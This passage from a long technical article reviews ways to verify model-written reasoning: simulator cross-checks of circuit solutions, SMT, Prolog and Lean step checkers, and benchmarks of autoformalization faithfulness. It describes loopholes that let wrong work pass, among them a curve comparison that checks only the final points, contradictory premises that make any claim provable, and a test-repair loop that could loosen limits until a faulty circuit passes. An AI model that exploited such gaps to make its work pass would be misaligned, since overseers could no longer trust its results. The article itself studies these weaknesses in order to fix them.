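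Retries can add to the problem. They stop when the two results agree, so each new attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to match a wrong netlist. An evaluation should report how many wrong answers the system accepts before and after retries.

The team also read the solutions with correct answers and reported no faulty derivations and no errors that cancelled out. This finding applies only to these solutions. The comparison would still accept a solution with the cancelling sign errors discussed earlier.

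### Errors inherited from a shared misreading

The one wrong answer that passed in the first textbook came from a misread diagram, and the mistake appeared in both the solution and the netlist. Steps 4 and 5 both start from the description that Gemini produced in steps 1 to 3. The solver also receives the original diagram, but it is instructed to follow the description wherever the two conflict.

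Some misreadings make Gemini's solution disagree with the simulation. Chen and colleagues suggest that many misreadings are random and leave a circuit that is harder to solve or has no solution. Gemini may then make different assumptions in the solution and the netlist. Misreadings are more dangerous when they leave a clear, solvable circuit, as with the upside-down 20 V source discussed earlier.

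Such errors account for 11 of the 24 failures that remained after human help across the hand-drawn sets, and for all seven in the second textbook. The system requested human help only when its two results differed, so people didn't correct these errors.

A model can score well on tests of diagram reading and still make errors when it describes a whole circuit. In tests by Akbari and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on both detecting components and identifying connections, but it described only 31 of the 43 diagrams in the second textbook without error. A full description also has to get every value, polarity and current direction right. Even a circuit with six components leaves many chances for a small mistake, and one reversed arrow is enough to change the answer.

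The problem's wording can help when the model misreads the diagram. In one problem, Gemini misread how the elements were connected, but the text said that two sources were in series with a resistor, and both results were correct. An examiner can help by stating polarities and current directions in words. The team also plans a program that redraws the circuit from Gemini's description so that a person can compare it with the original. Using a different model to read the diagram for the netlist would also help, unless both models tend to misread the same symbols.

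### Comparing curves by their last points

Many of the problems ask for a voltage or current as a function of time. The comparison program first checks the whole curve. If the difference is too large, it checks only the last 5% of the data points, and accepts the solution if those agree.

This second chance exists because a correct steady-state solution can differ from the early part of the simulated curve. For ordinary circuit problems, the netlist instructions always require a simulation over time, even if the problem asks only for the steady response to a sinusoidal source, and the simulated circuit may need a while to settle.

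But the rule also accepts wrong answers about how a circuit settles. Suppose a capacitor charges from zero to 5 V with a time constant of 1 ms, and a solution gives 2 ms by mistake:

correct: v(t) = 5 (1 − e^(−t/1 ms))

wrong: v(t) = 5 (1 − e^(−t/2 ms))

At 1.39 ms the correct voltage is 3.75 V and the wrong formula gives 2.50 V. With evenly spaced points in a 20 ms run, the last 5% begin at 19 ms, where the correct voltage is 5.0000 V and the wrong formula gives 4.9996 V. Any tolerance of 0.4 mV or more accepts the solution, although its time constant is off by a factor of two. A solution with a constant voltage of 5 V would also pass.

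The same rule can hide an error in the netlist. For example, if the model wrongly omits `uic`, the simulation gives a flat line at the final voltage. A correct charging curve differs from that line at first but matches it at the end, so the comparison accepts the solution and the netlist error goes undetected.

The program applies the rule to frequency responses too, although they have no transient that must settle. A simple low-pass filter passes slow signals and blocks fast ones. If a solution doubles the filter's time constant, the output at a thousand times the correct cutoff frequency is 0.0005 of the input instead of 0.001. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 would accept this value, even though the solution puts the cutoff at half the correct frequency.

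Chen and colleagues report that the procedure correctly distinguished matches from mismatches for all 66 problems, so the rule caused no errors there. A safer version would use the second chance only when the required answer is the steady behaviour, and would require agreement over the whole curve when the required answer is v(t).

### How reliably models read and edit netlists

A model can also get a netlist wrong without misreading the diagram. On the first textbook's printed diagrams, 56 of the 66 simulations gave the right result at the first attempt. Three netlists failed to run, which is easy to notice, and worked after Gemini rewrote them. The other seven ran but gave a wrong result. Three of those seven gave the right result when Gemini rewrote the netlist from the same description, so the mistake was probably made in writing the netlist.

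*NetlistBench* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested netlist skills separately from diagram reading and problem solving. Its 2,342 tasks included changing a value, adding a component and listing what connects to a terminal. A program converted each edited netlist into a list of components, connections and values, and compared this with the correct list. The main test used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, with their reasoning modes off. A separate run turned reasoning on for one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

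| Task | Six models, reasoning off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a component's value | 96–100% | 98% | 99% |
| Add a component | 41–83% | 41% | 55% |
| Find the neighbours of a terminal | 2–97% | 12% | 93% |
| Judge whether two netlists describe the same circuit | 49–90% | 49% | 97% |
| Make 15 linked edits | 0–34% | 0% | 31% |

The easy tasks involve text that is on one line. The harder ones depend on connections, which a netlist records only by repeating node names. To find everything joined to node 2 of the two-loop circuit, a reader has to check every component line for a 2 in the node positions and ignore the 2s that are resistances.

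A small editing mistake can produce a netlist that still runs but gives the wrong current. To add the ammeter from the previous section, a model must insert the line `VM1 1 4 0` and change the first node of R1 from 1 to 4. If it leaves R1 unchanged, one end of the ammeter is unconnected. The circuit still has a solution, and the middle node is still at 12 V, but the ammeter reads 0 A instead of −1 A.

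Long edits often fail because every part has to be right. The best score on 15 linked edits was 34%. A model with a 93% chance of getting each edit right would score the same if its errors were independent (0.93^15 ≈ 0.34). Ma and colleagues recommend splitting long edits into smaller ones and checking the netlist's structure after each.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a textbook problem. The test fails a model for renaming a node it should have left alone, even though a consistent renaming doesn't change the simulation. The test's circuits are also transistor designs, many with 20 or more components, while the diagrams from the first textbook average fewer than six. Reasoning also makes a large difference, raising Qwen3.6-Flash's score in a smaller test from 45% to 85% overall and from 0% to 54% on the 15-edit tasks.

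### Testing the netlist before using it

Some netlist errors are detectable without a second answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVSR*, used a model to turn a circuit diagram into a netlist for Lcapy, the symbolic program mentioned earlier. Their system then applies four tests in order:

1. Each line must follow the netlist format.
2. The circuit must have a ground and an independent source.
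3. Its equations must be solvable, with no short-circuited sources or floating nodes.
4. Lcapy must be able to derive the kind of expression that the problem asks for.

If a test fails, the model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to three generations in all.

These tests show that the netlist describes a workable circuit, but not that it matches the diagram. For example, the two-loop circuit with its 20 V source reversed would pass all four.

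Once the netlist passes, the model plans the solution and calls symbolic tools that set up and solve the equations. This division of labour suits the models' abilities, since Akbari and colleagues found that leading commercial models scored above 85% on reading circuits but at most about 19% on deriving formulas from them. On the formula problems from that benchmark, Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 30% to 59% over models that wrote the formula directly. Their method could also handle problems without component values, like the four that ngspice couldn't simulate.

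Having a symbolic program do all the algebra removes one safeguard. In the Georgia Tech system, the model's own derivation and the simulation each produce an answer, and an error in the netlist usually makes the two disagree. With only the symbolic program's answer, there is nothing to compare, so a netlist that is wrong but solvable produces a wrong answer. Keeping the model's derivation as a cross-check would restore the comparison, although both answers could still be wrong in the same way if they relied on the same misreading.

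Simulator feedback can also help to repair files that a model has written. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AnalogVerifier*, used it for testbenches, which are netlists with added input signals and pass or fail limits for testing a design. Their system writes the testbenches from the datasheets of five industrial circuits and runs them in ngspice. What it does next depends on the failure:

- After a syntax error, the language model rewrites the faulty code.
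- If the simulation doesn't converge, a program allows more time for the circuit to settle and reschedules the input signals.
- If the circuit fails a test, a program checks whether SymPy calculated the limit from values in the datasheet. If it did, the system reports a fault in the design. If not, it derives the limit again.

Without the last rule, a repair loop that aimed only for a passing result could loosen the limit until a faulty circuit passed. When the language model did the symbolic calculation instead of SymPy, the share of working testbenches fell from 92% to 54% for an amplifier and from 95% to 56% for a comparator.

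Across five circuits and three models, 29% to 90% of the testbenches worked before repair, and 82% to 100% worked afterwards. These percentages count only the tests the system wrote. For a ring oscillator, 93% of the testbenches written with GPT-5.1 worked, but they covered only 16% of the tests human engineers had listed. Repair didn't increase that coverage, because a simulator can return errors only for the tests it receives.

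## Checking each step with a symbolic solver

A symbolic solver can check whether a line of a derivation follows from the lines above it, if the lines are written as formulas. A circuit simulator computes values but can't perform this check.

Premises entail a claim if the claim is true in every case where the premises are true. Two unknown currents allow infinitely many cases, too many to check one at a time, so the solver searches for a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the claim is false. The checker gives the solver the premises and the negation of the claim. If no case satisfies all of them, the step follows. Otherwise the step doesn't follow, and the solver can print the counterexample.

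### The test on the two-loop circuit

Suppose a solution has both mesh equations right and then claims that i1 = 1. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, the test is:

```
(declare-const i1 Real)
(declare-const i2 Real)
(assert (= (- (* 6 i1) (* 4 i2)) 10))
(assert (= (- (* 6 i2) (* 4 i1)) (- 20)))
(assert (not (= i1 1)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its operands, so the first assertion means 6 i1 − 4 i2 = 10. Z3 returns `sat` (satisfiable) with i1 = −1 and i2 = −4. These currents satisfy both equations but not the claim, so the claim doesn't follow. If the claim is i1 = −1 instead, no currents satisfy all three assertions, so Z3 returns `unsat` and the step passes.

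A step that fails this test may be false, or it may only lack support. The checker distinguishes these cases by running the premises again with the claim itself instead of its negation. With i1 = 1, the left-mesh equation gives i2 = −1, which makes the left side of the right-mesh equation −10 instead of −20. No currents satisfy both the premises and the claim, so the premises contradict the claim.

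| Premises with the negated step | Premises with the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | sat | The step follows |
| sat | unsat | The premises contradict the step |
| sat | sat | The step lacks support |
| unsat | unsat | The premises contradict each other |

The verdict depends on which premises are available. If the solution has only the left-mesh equation so far, i1 = 1 is possible (with i2 = −1) and so is i1 = −1 (with i2 = −4). Both claims then lack support because neither follows from that equation alone, although one of them is the correct answer.

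A checker that runs only the entailment test would get the last row of the table wrong. Contradictory premises can't all be true at once, so no claim has a counterexample and every claim passes. If the checker kept i1 = 1 as a premise for later lines, it would accept v = 1,000 V. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write SMT programs, lists inconsistent assumptions among the ways a solver can return a valid result for the wrong problem.

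The test also catches the cancelling sign errors from the first section. The premises are the two mesh equations and the correct relation v = 10 − 2 i1, which together entail i1 = −1 and v = 12. The checker therefore passes v = 12 but fails i1 = 1. It also fails v = 10 + 2 i1, because the right side is 8 while v is 12.

This works because the premises describe the circuit correctly. If the checker took its premises from the solution's equations, it could only test the algebra. Suppose the solution gets the sign of the 20 V source wrong and writes −4 i1 + 6 i2 = 20. Together with the left-mesh equation, this entails i1 = 7, and every later step could pass. Premises taken from the problem contradict the faulty equation.

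### When there is no verdict

Z3 can decide any set of linear equations over the real numbers, given enough time. It may return `unknown` for other formulas, such as those with exponentials (as in the capacitor's charging curve), products of unknown whole numbers, or general rules like "every child under 21 qualifies". It can also return `unknown` when it reaches a time limit. An `unknown` is no evidence about the step, so a checker that counts it as a pass would accept some false steps, and one that counts it as a failure would reject some true ones.

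The solver cannot check some steps because they have no translation into its language. For example, one tax-law solution includes the step "There might be jurisdictional implications." This expresses a possibility, whereas the usual SMT formulas express definite statements. Such a step may be sensible, so a checker should report it separately from a false one.

### VeriCoT

In the circuit problem, a person can write the premises in advance. Reasoning about a legal or medical question often draws on facts scattered through a document, or on common sense that nobody has written down. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find these premises as well as to translate the steps. Their system, VeriCoT, handles each step of a chain of thought as follows:

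1. **Translation.** The model writes the step in SMT-LIB, using the names it has already declared for people, properties and quantities. If these aren't enough, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, the system marks the step untranslatable and moves on.
2. **Consistency check.** Z3 tests whether the statements established so far contradict the step. If they do, the system records a contradiction and leaves the step out of the established statements.
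3. **Entailment check.** If the established statements entail the step, it passes and joins them.
4. **Premise generation.** If they neither entail nor contradict it, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, the source document or common sense, and translates them too. Z3 filters out any that contradict the established statements. If the step now follows, it passes. If not, the system marks it ungrounded. In both cases the new premises and the step join the established statements.
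5. **Premise judging.** As an option, a model acting as judge examines each premise. For a premise from a document, it decides whether the document supports it. For a common-sense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context.

The chain passes only if every step does. The algorithm adds even an ungrounded step to the established statements, so later steps that depend on it can still pass, and the error is confined to the step where it arose. The algorithm has no separate label for `unknown` solver results, so implementers must decide how to treat them.

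Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023:

| Step | Premise added to support it | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
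| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | |

The age limit follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The rule for children under 21 covers everyone aged 18 or younger, so it entails the narrower rule in the solution. The conclusion follows from the three earlier steps.

The entailment check verifies almost nothing on the first step, because any statement entails itself. That step depends on whether the question actually contains the information, which only the model that proposed the premise, or the judge, has assessed.

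The example also shows how easily a contradicted step can be confused with an unsupported one. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with the premise about ages. But that premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18. An age of 14 satisfies both statements, so the step is ungrounded by the algorithm's own rules. To find a contradiction, the system would also need the premise that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

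On tax-law questions, the judge rated 93.5% of the premises from documents as well grounded and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. It rated only 77.0% of the common-sense premises as necessary for the step they supported. These ratings come from a language model, so they are weaker evidence than a human review.

### Three chains that failed

The paper prints one example of each kind of failure. All three chains reached the right conclusion.

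The ungrounded example is a puzzle about animals. One step states that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist". The solution doesn't need the second claim, and VeriCoT found no premise to support it. The claim is false, because in the puzzle the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT hadn't included that fact among its premises, so it reported missing support instead of a contradiction. An "ungrounded" verdict therefore means that the system failed to find support, and the source may still contain facts that support or contradict the claim.

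The contradiction comes from a question about whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The solution's conclusion was that large drug molecules pass through these pores. But according to its premises, only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons can pass through, and a common-sense premise was that all large drug molecules are heavier than that.

The model then rewrote the chain, and the new version passed. Its premises were that pores made of the protein Cx43 are connexin hemichannels, that hemichannels admit nothing above 1,000 daltons, that Cx43 pores admit macromolecules, and that every macromolecule is above 1,000 daltons. These can all be true only if there are no Cx43 pores or no macromolecules. Z3 counts them as consistent because nothing in them requires both to exist. A checker could catch this by adding a premise that at least one of each exists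 and testing again.

The sentence about jurisdictional implications is the example that can't be translated. The argument didn't depend on it, but one such sentence is enough to make a whole chain fail.

### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small artificial puzzles with explicit facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. They report the share of chains that passed, the share of passing chains whose final answer was correct (precision), and the accuracy of all the answers. From these figures one can calculate how often the answer was correct when the chain did not pass.

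For ProofWriter, 45.2% of chains passed and 94.1% of those had correct answers, so 42.5% of all chains both passed and had correct answers. Overall accuracy was 75.8%, so the other 33.3% of chains with correct answers did not pass. In total, 54.8% of chains did not pass, and 60.8% of those (33.3/54.8) had correct answers.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
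| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers, chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers, chains that did not pass | 60.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

On the ProofWriter puzzles, answers whose chains passed were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest. On BioASQ's medical questions, the difference was only 3.8 percentage points. Only about 86 chains passed there, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +13 points. On SARA's legal questions, where about 56 chains passed, the difference was 8.2 points and the interval runs from −2 to +18. The data therefore support the paper's description of a pass as a strong predictor of correct answers for the puzzles, but don't establish that a pass predicts correctness at all for the medical or legal questions.

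A failure is even less informative on those two datasets, since about four in five failed chains had correct answers. On BioASQ, VeriCoT passed about 26% of the chains with correct answers and 21% of those with wrong ones.

These results measure whether the answers are correct, but VeriCoT is meant to check the reasoning. Some of the failed chains with correct answers contained real flaws, so VeriCoT correctly rejected them. To measure how often it rejects sound reasoning, people would have to read the failed chains and judge the steps.

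Most of the chains that passed did so because of premise generation. Without it, the pass rate on ProofWriter fell from 45.2% to 3.3%, and on SARA only two of the 367 chains passed, one with a wrong answer. But the added premises are the least certain part of the method. ProofWriter's puzzles state nearly everything a solution needs, but a medical argument depends on background knowledge that the model has to supply.

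Stronger models also now need the least help on the easy puzzles. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…*, compared models that reason in words with models that translate the problem and leave the deduction to a solver. On ProofWriter and two similar datasets, the solver typically added less than one percentage point for leading models of 2025. The difference was larger on artificial problems that required 14 to 17 steps, where the solver method kept 76.7% of its accuracy and reasoning in words kept 62.2%. Wang and colleagues studied solving rather than checking, but the result suggests that a solver is most useful for long deductions.

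### SymDiag and the trouble with "not" in Prolog

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same entailment test with a different kind of solver. For each step, it collects the premises so far, the step's claim and any constraints, such as units or limits on a variable's range. It then tests whether the premises and constraints are consistent and whether they entail the claim. It translates every step twice and compares the two versions to find translation errors. A chain passes only if all its steps pass in at least one approved translation.

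The translations are programs in Prolog, a language for facts and rules. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. The benefits example could look like this:

```
qualifies(X) :- age(X, A), A < 21, lives_with(X, Y), parent(Y, X).
age(charlie, 18).
lives_with(charlie, bob).
parent(alice, dana).
```

The first line means that X qualifies if X is under 21 and lives with a parent. The program lacks the fact that Bob is Charlie's parent, so Prolog can't derive `qualifies(charlie)` and the query fails. If a checker then runs the negated query, `\+ qualifies(charlie)`, it succeeds, because plain Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false.

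In ordinary logic, by contrast, these facts leave open whether Bob is Charlie's parent, so the claim that Charlie qualifies lacks support but isn't false. Plain Prolog returns the same result whether Bob is Charlie's uncle or the translator forgot to say that Bob is Charlie's father. Yet SymDiag is supposed to tell a missing premise from other errors and to supply counterexamples. Cui and colleagues define their test with ordinary logical negation and do not explain how the Prolog programs carry it out.

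There are several ways to do it:

- The program can contain explicit negative facts, such as `not_parent(bob, charlie)`, and rules for deriving negative conclusions. If Prolog can derive neither the claim nor its explicit opposite, a premise is missing.
- The checker can search for a fact that would make the query succeed. If adding `parent(bob, charlie)` is enough and nothing in the text rules it out, that fact is the missing premise.
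- For equations, Prolog systems offer constraint libraries that solve for unknown numbers. Such a library can find that i1 = −1 and i2 = −4 satisfy the mesh equations but not i1 = 1, much as Z3 does.

Prolog's treatment is right for some ProofWriter puzzles, which use a closed-world rule under which anything the facts and rules don't prove counts as false. VeriCoT's test questions included some of these puzzles. A correct answer of "false, because nothing proves it" would lack support in Z3 unless the checker added the closed-world rule as a premise. The checker has to follow the problem's convention, as it does for the direction of a current.

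Cui and colleagues evaluated SymDiag on 240 chains of thought with hand-checked labels, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. A chain counted as faithful only if its answer was correct and its steps had no verifiable defect. SymDiag reached an F1 score of 70.7 and outperformed all four alternatives, including answer matching and a panel of LLM judges. Its score fell most when the team removed the step-by-step symbolic check, which suggests that the solver improves the results beyond what translation alone achieves.

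F1 combines two measures of how well a checker finds a given kind of case. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right, recall is the share of all such cases that the checker flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A single F1 score is hard to turn into error rates. A score of 70.7 could come from precision and recall of 70.7% each, or from 100% recall and 54.7% precision. A checker that flagged every chain would also score 70.7 if unfaithful chains were the cases to find and made up 54.7% of the sample. The comparison with the other methods is more informative, since they all judged the same chains. The false acceptance and false rejection rates would be more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular verdict.

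### Proving steps in Lean

SMT solvers search for an answer automatically, but only for certain kinds of formula. Lean can express far more mathematics, including general theorems about numbers and functions. In exchange, someone has to supply a proof. The correct value of i1 looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem step (i1 i2 : ℝ)
    (h1 : 6 * i1 - 4 * i2 = 10)
    (h2 : -4 * i1 + 6 * i2 = -20) :
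    i1 = -1 := by
  linarith
```

The lines h1 and h2 are the premises, and the claim comes after the last colon. The command `linarith` finds a proof by adding multiples of the premises, here three times h1 and twice h2, as in the hand calculation.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to written solutions of mathematics problems. A language model splits the solution into steps. GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each step, with the relevant earlier results as premises, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives the original price as $36. The theorem's premises are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price. Lean proves that the original price is 36, but it doesn't check that "60% off" means multiplying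 by 0.4, because the premises already assume this.

Each step ends in one of four states:

- it needs no verification, for example because it only repeats something
- the translation into Lean failed
- Lean accepted a proof
- the prover found no proof

The last state is ambiguous. If the step claims i1 = 1, no proof exists and all 16 attempts fail. But they can also fail because a true statement is too hard for the prover, or because the translation turned a correct step into a false theorem. Unlike Z3, the prover doesn't produce a counterexample when its attempts fail.

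One remedy is to try to prove the negation of a step too. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of mathematical reasoning into Lean, gives a prover both the theorem and its negation, and the result is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". For a theorem about all values of i1 and i2, the negation is that at least one exception exists. A refutation therefore shows that the step doesn't follow from its premises, but not whether they contradict it. With only the left-mesh equation as a premise, the correct claim i1 = −1 would be refuted, because i1 = 1 and i2 = −1 also satisfy that equation.

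Safe handles the ambiguity statistically. A small neural network reads the sequence of states, without the text of the steps, and estimates the chance that the final answer is correct. The system multiplies a weighted version of this score by one from a process reward model, then picks the highest-scoring of five solutions to the same problem.

The team collected 43,652 steps from solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1, wrote for 500 problems. GPT-4o produced valid Lean theorems for 30,809 of them, or 71%, and the prover proved 25,017 of these, or 57% of all steps. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover failed to prove. The difference is modest partly because a solution can contain many sound steps and one mistake that makes its final answer wrong.

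The results on MATH-500 show how much this evidence helps in choosing among five solutions:

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Most common answer | Lean states only | Best process reward model | Safe | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 26.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% | 34.7% | 36.3% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeekMath | 40.8% | 39.3% | 48.2% | 49.7% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
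| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 50.5% | 55.1% | 58.1% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 87.8% |

The Lean states are clearly useful on their own for the three weaker models, even though the network receives only one of four symbols per step. The network may also learn something other than logic, such as how hard a problem is, because hard problems probably produce more failed translations and proofs, and models get them wrong more often.

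Adding the states to a process reward model raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Combining any two scores accounts for some of that gain. When Liu and colleagues combined pairs of ordinary reward models, the best pair came within 0.4 to 0.7 points of Safe for three of the four models. On 500 problems, a gap of 0.4 points is two problems. Safe also needed about four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

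GPT-4o and the prover date from 2024, and later models write much better Lean, but research mathematics is still hard to translate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean's libraries lack many of the concepts used in research proofs, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance.

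### Proofs written in Lean from the start

If a model writes its proof directly in Lean, there are no informal steps to translate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

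No person could have read all the steps in a day, but computers could check them. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. **The formal statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
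3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard about how to interpret Lean code written by AI. Comparing the statements matters because a valid Lean proof can prove something other than the paper's theorem. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the post discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case the paper proved a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed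 otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could have wrongly concluded that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

The fourth criterion guards against faults in Lean itself. Lean's kernel, the program that accepts or rejects each inference, can have bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes a kernel bug that was exploited to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

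Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language, which reduces that risk because the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein also confirmed that the proof's code relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with only about 76,000 lines, and it passed the same kinds of check.

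Safe needed 30,809 new formal statements for 500 problems, and a mistake in any of them could mean that the proof didn't check the intended step. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to examine one formal statement, which mathematicians had settled on long before the proof existed.

A model could also solve the two-loop circuit in Lean. This would remove the need to translate a chain of thought, but somebody would still have to check h1 and h2 against the diagram and the declared current directions.

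## When the translation into logic is wrong

In VeriCoT, SymDiag and Safe, a language model translates each reasoning step into a formula (autoformalization). The solver checks only the formula, so it can't detect a translation that changes the step's meaning.

A translation that compiles is well formed, but it may still state the wrong thing. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a Lean translation as faithful only if it compiles and two language models from different developers approve it. Comparing a translation with an expert's version can also mislead, because experts make the same mistakes. *Ground False* reports errors in the reference formulas of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics in Lean. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful references ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%.

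### Error induction, silent correction and semantic drift

Error induction turns a correct step into a formula that doesn't follow from its premises. Silent correction turns a wrong step into a formula that does follow. Semantic drift is any change of meaning in translation, including changes that leave the solver's verdict the same. All three can happen in the two-loop circuit, where i1 = −1 A and v = 12 V:

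| Problem | Step in the solution | Formula | Solver's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error induction | i1 = −1 A | i1 = 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Silent correction | i1 = +1 A | i1 = −1 | Pass | Fail |
| Semantic drift | v = 12 V | v > 0 | Pass | Pass |

Error induction causes false rejections, and silent correction causes false acceptances. The drift in the last row does not affect this verdict, but the solver has established only that v is positive. If the translator translated "v = 13 V" the same way, the solver would accept a wrong step.

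Error induction often comes from a missing condition. FaithformBench, the benchmark of Lean translations, includes a step about the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1. Their product is 1 and their cubes sum to 3. Herald, a model trained to write Lean, kept the condition abc = 1 but left out the condition that a, b and c are roots. The resulting theorem is false, because 1, −1 and −1 also have a product of 1, but their cubes sum to −1.

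### How a false step becomes provable

One problem in FaithformBench has a real number x with 3^x = 5. It follows that 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45, but a corrupted step gives 51. Kimina, another specialised model, translated the step like this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 = 3 and 3^2 = 9. The premise h is therefore impossible, and any conclusion follows from it. Lean accepted a proof of a false claim because the translator had changed the variable's type.

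False steps became provable in other ways too:

- StepFun, also a specialised model, received the claim that 2 × 54 = 118 and wrote a theorem with the correct value, 108.
- GPT-5.2 received a wrong length of 12 for a line segment. It left out the points and the distance formula and wrote 12 = 12.
- Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim that a customer's change equals the amount paid *plus* the total cost. It made this equation a premise, and the proof simply repeated it.
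- Qwen Plus received a wrong factorisation, 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), and made n a natural number. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so both sides became 0.

Simple programs could catch some of these errors. The test for contradictory premises from the previous section would flag the impossible condition 3^x = 5. A second program could compare the numbers in the sentence with those in the formula, which would show that 118 had become 108. A third could flag any conclusion that repeats a premise or has the same expression on both sides. The rounded fractions would pass all three tests because the formula looks exactly like the sentence. Catching that error requires comparing the declared type of n with the problem.

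### How FaithformBench measures translators

Most tests of autoformalization use only correct mathematics, so they can't detect silent correction. FaithformBench pairs correct steps with corrupted ones. Its builders took 1,179 solutions from ProcessBench in which experts had found no errors, and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 split each solution into steps and listed the earlier steps that each one depends on. Steps that only introduce notation, such as "Let x = 5", make no claim to test. Without these, 12,784 steps remained.
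2. GPT-5.2 wrote a corrupted version of every step. Its instructions asked for a small, plausible mistake, such as a wrong sign or a dropped coefficient, and ruled out obvious nonsense like 1 = 2.
3. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean theorems. Four were small models trained for the task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun), and four were general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus).
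4. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a later version of the prover in Safe, made up to two attempts to prove each theorem and its negation.

The method depends on the corrupted steps being wrong. On average, three language models judged 97.8% of them to be wrong. One of these models, GPT-5.2, had written the corruptions, so the human check matters more. Four people examined a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, the person accepted a corruption that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Leaving out every doubtful corruption changed no main result by more than 0.01.

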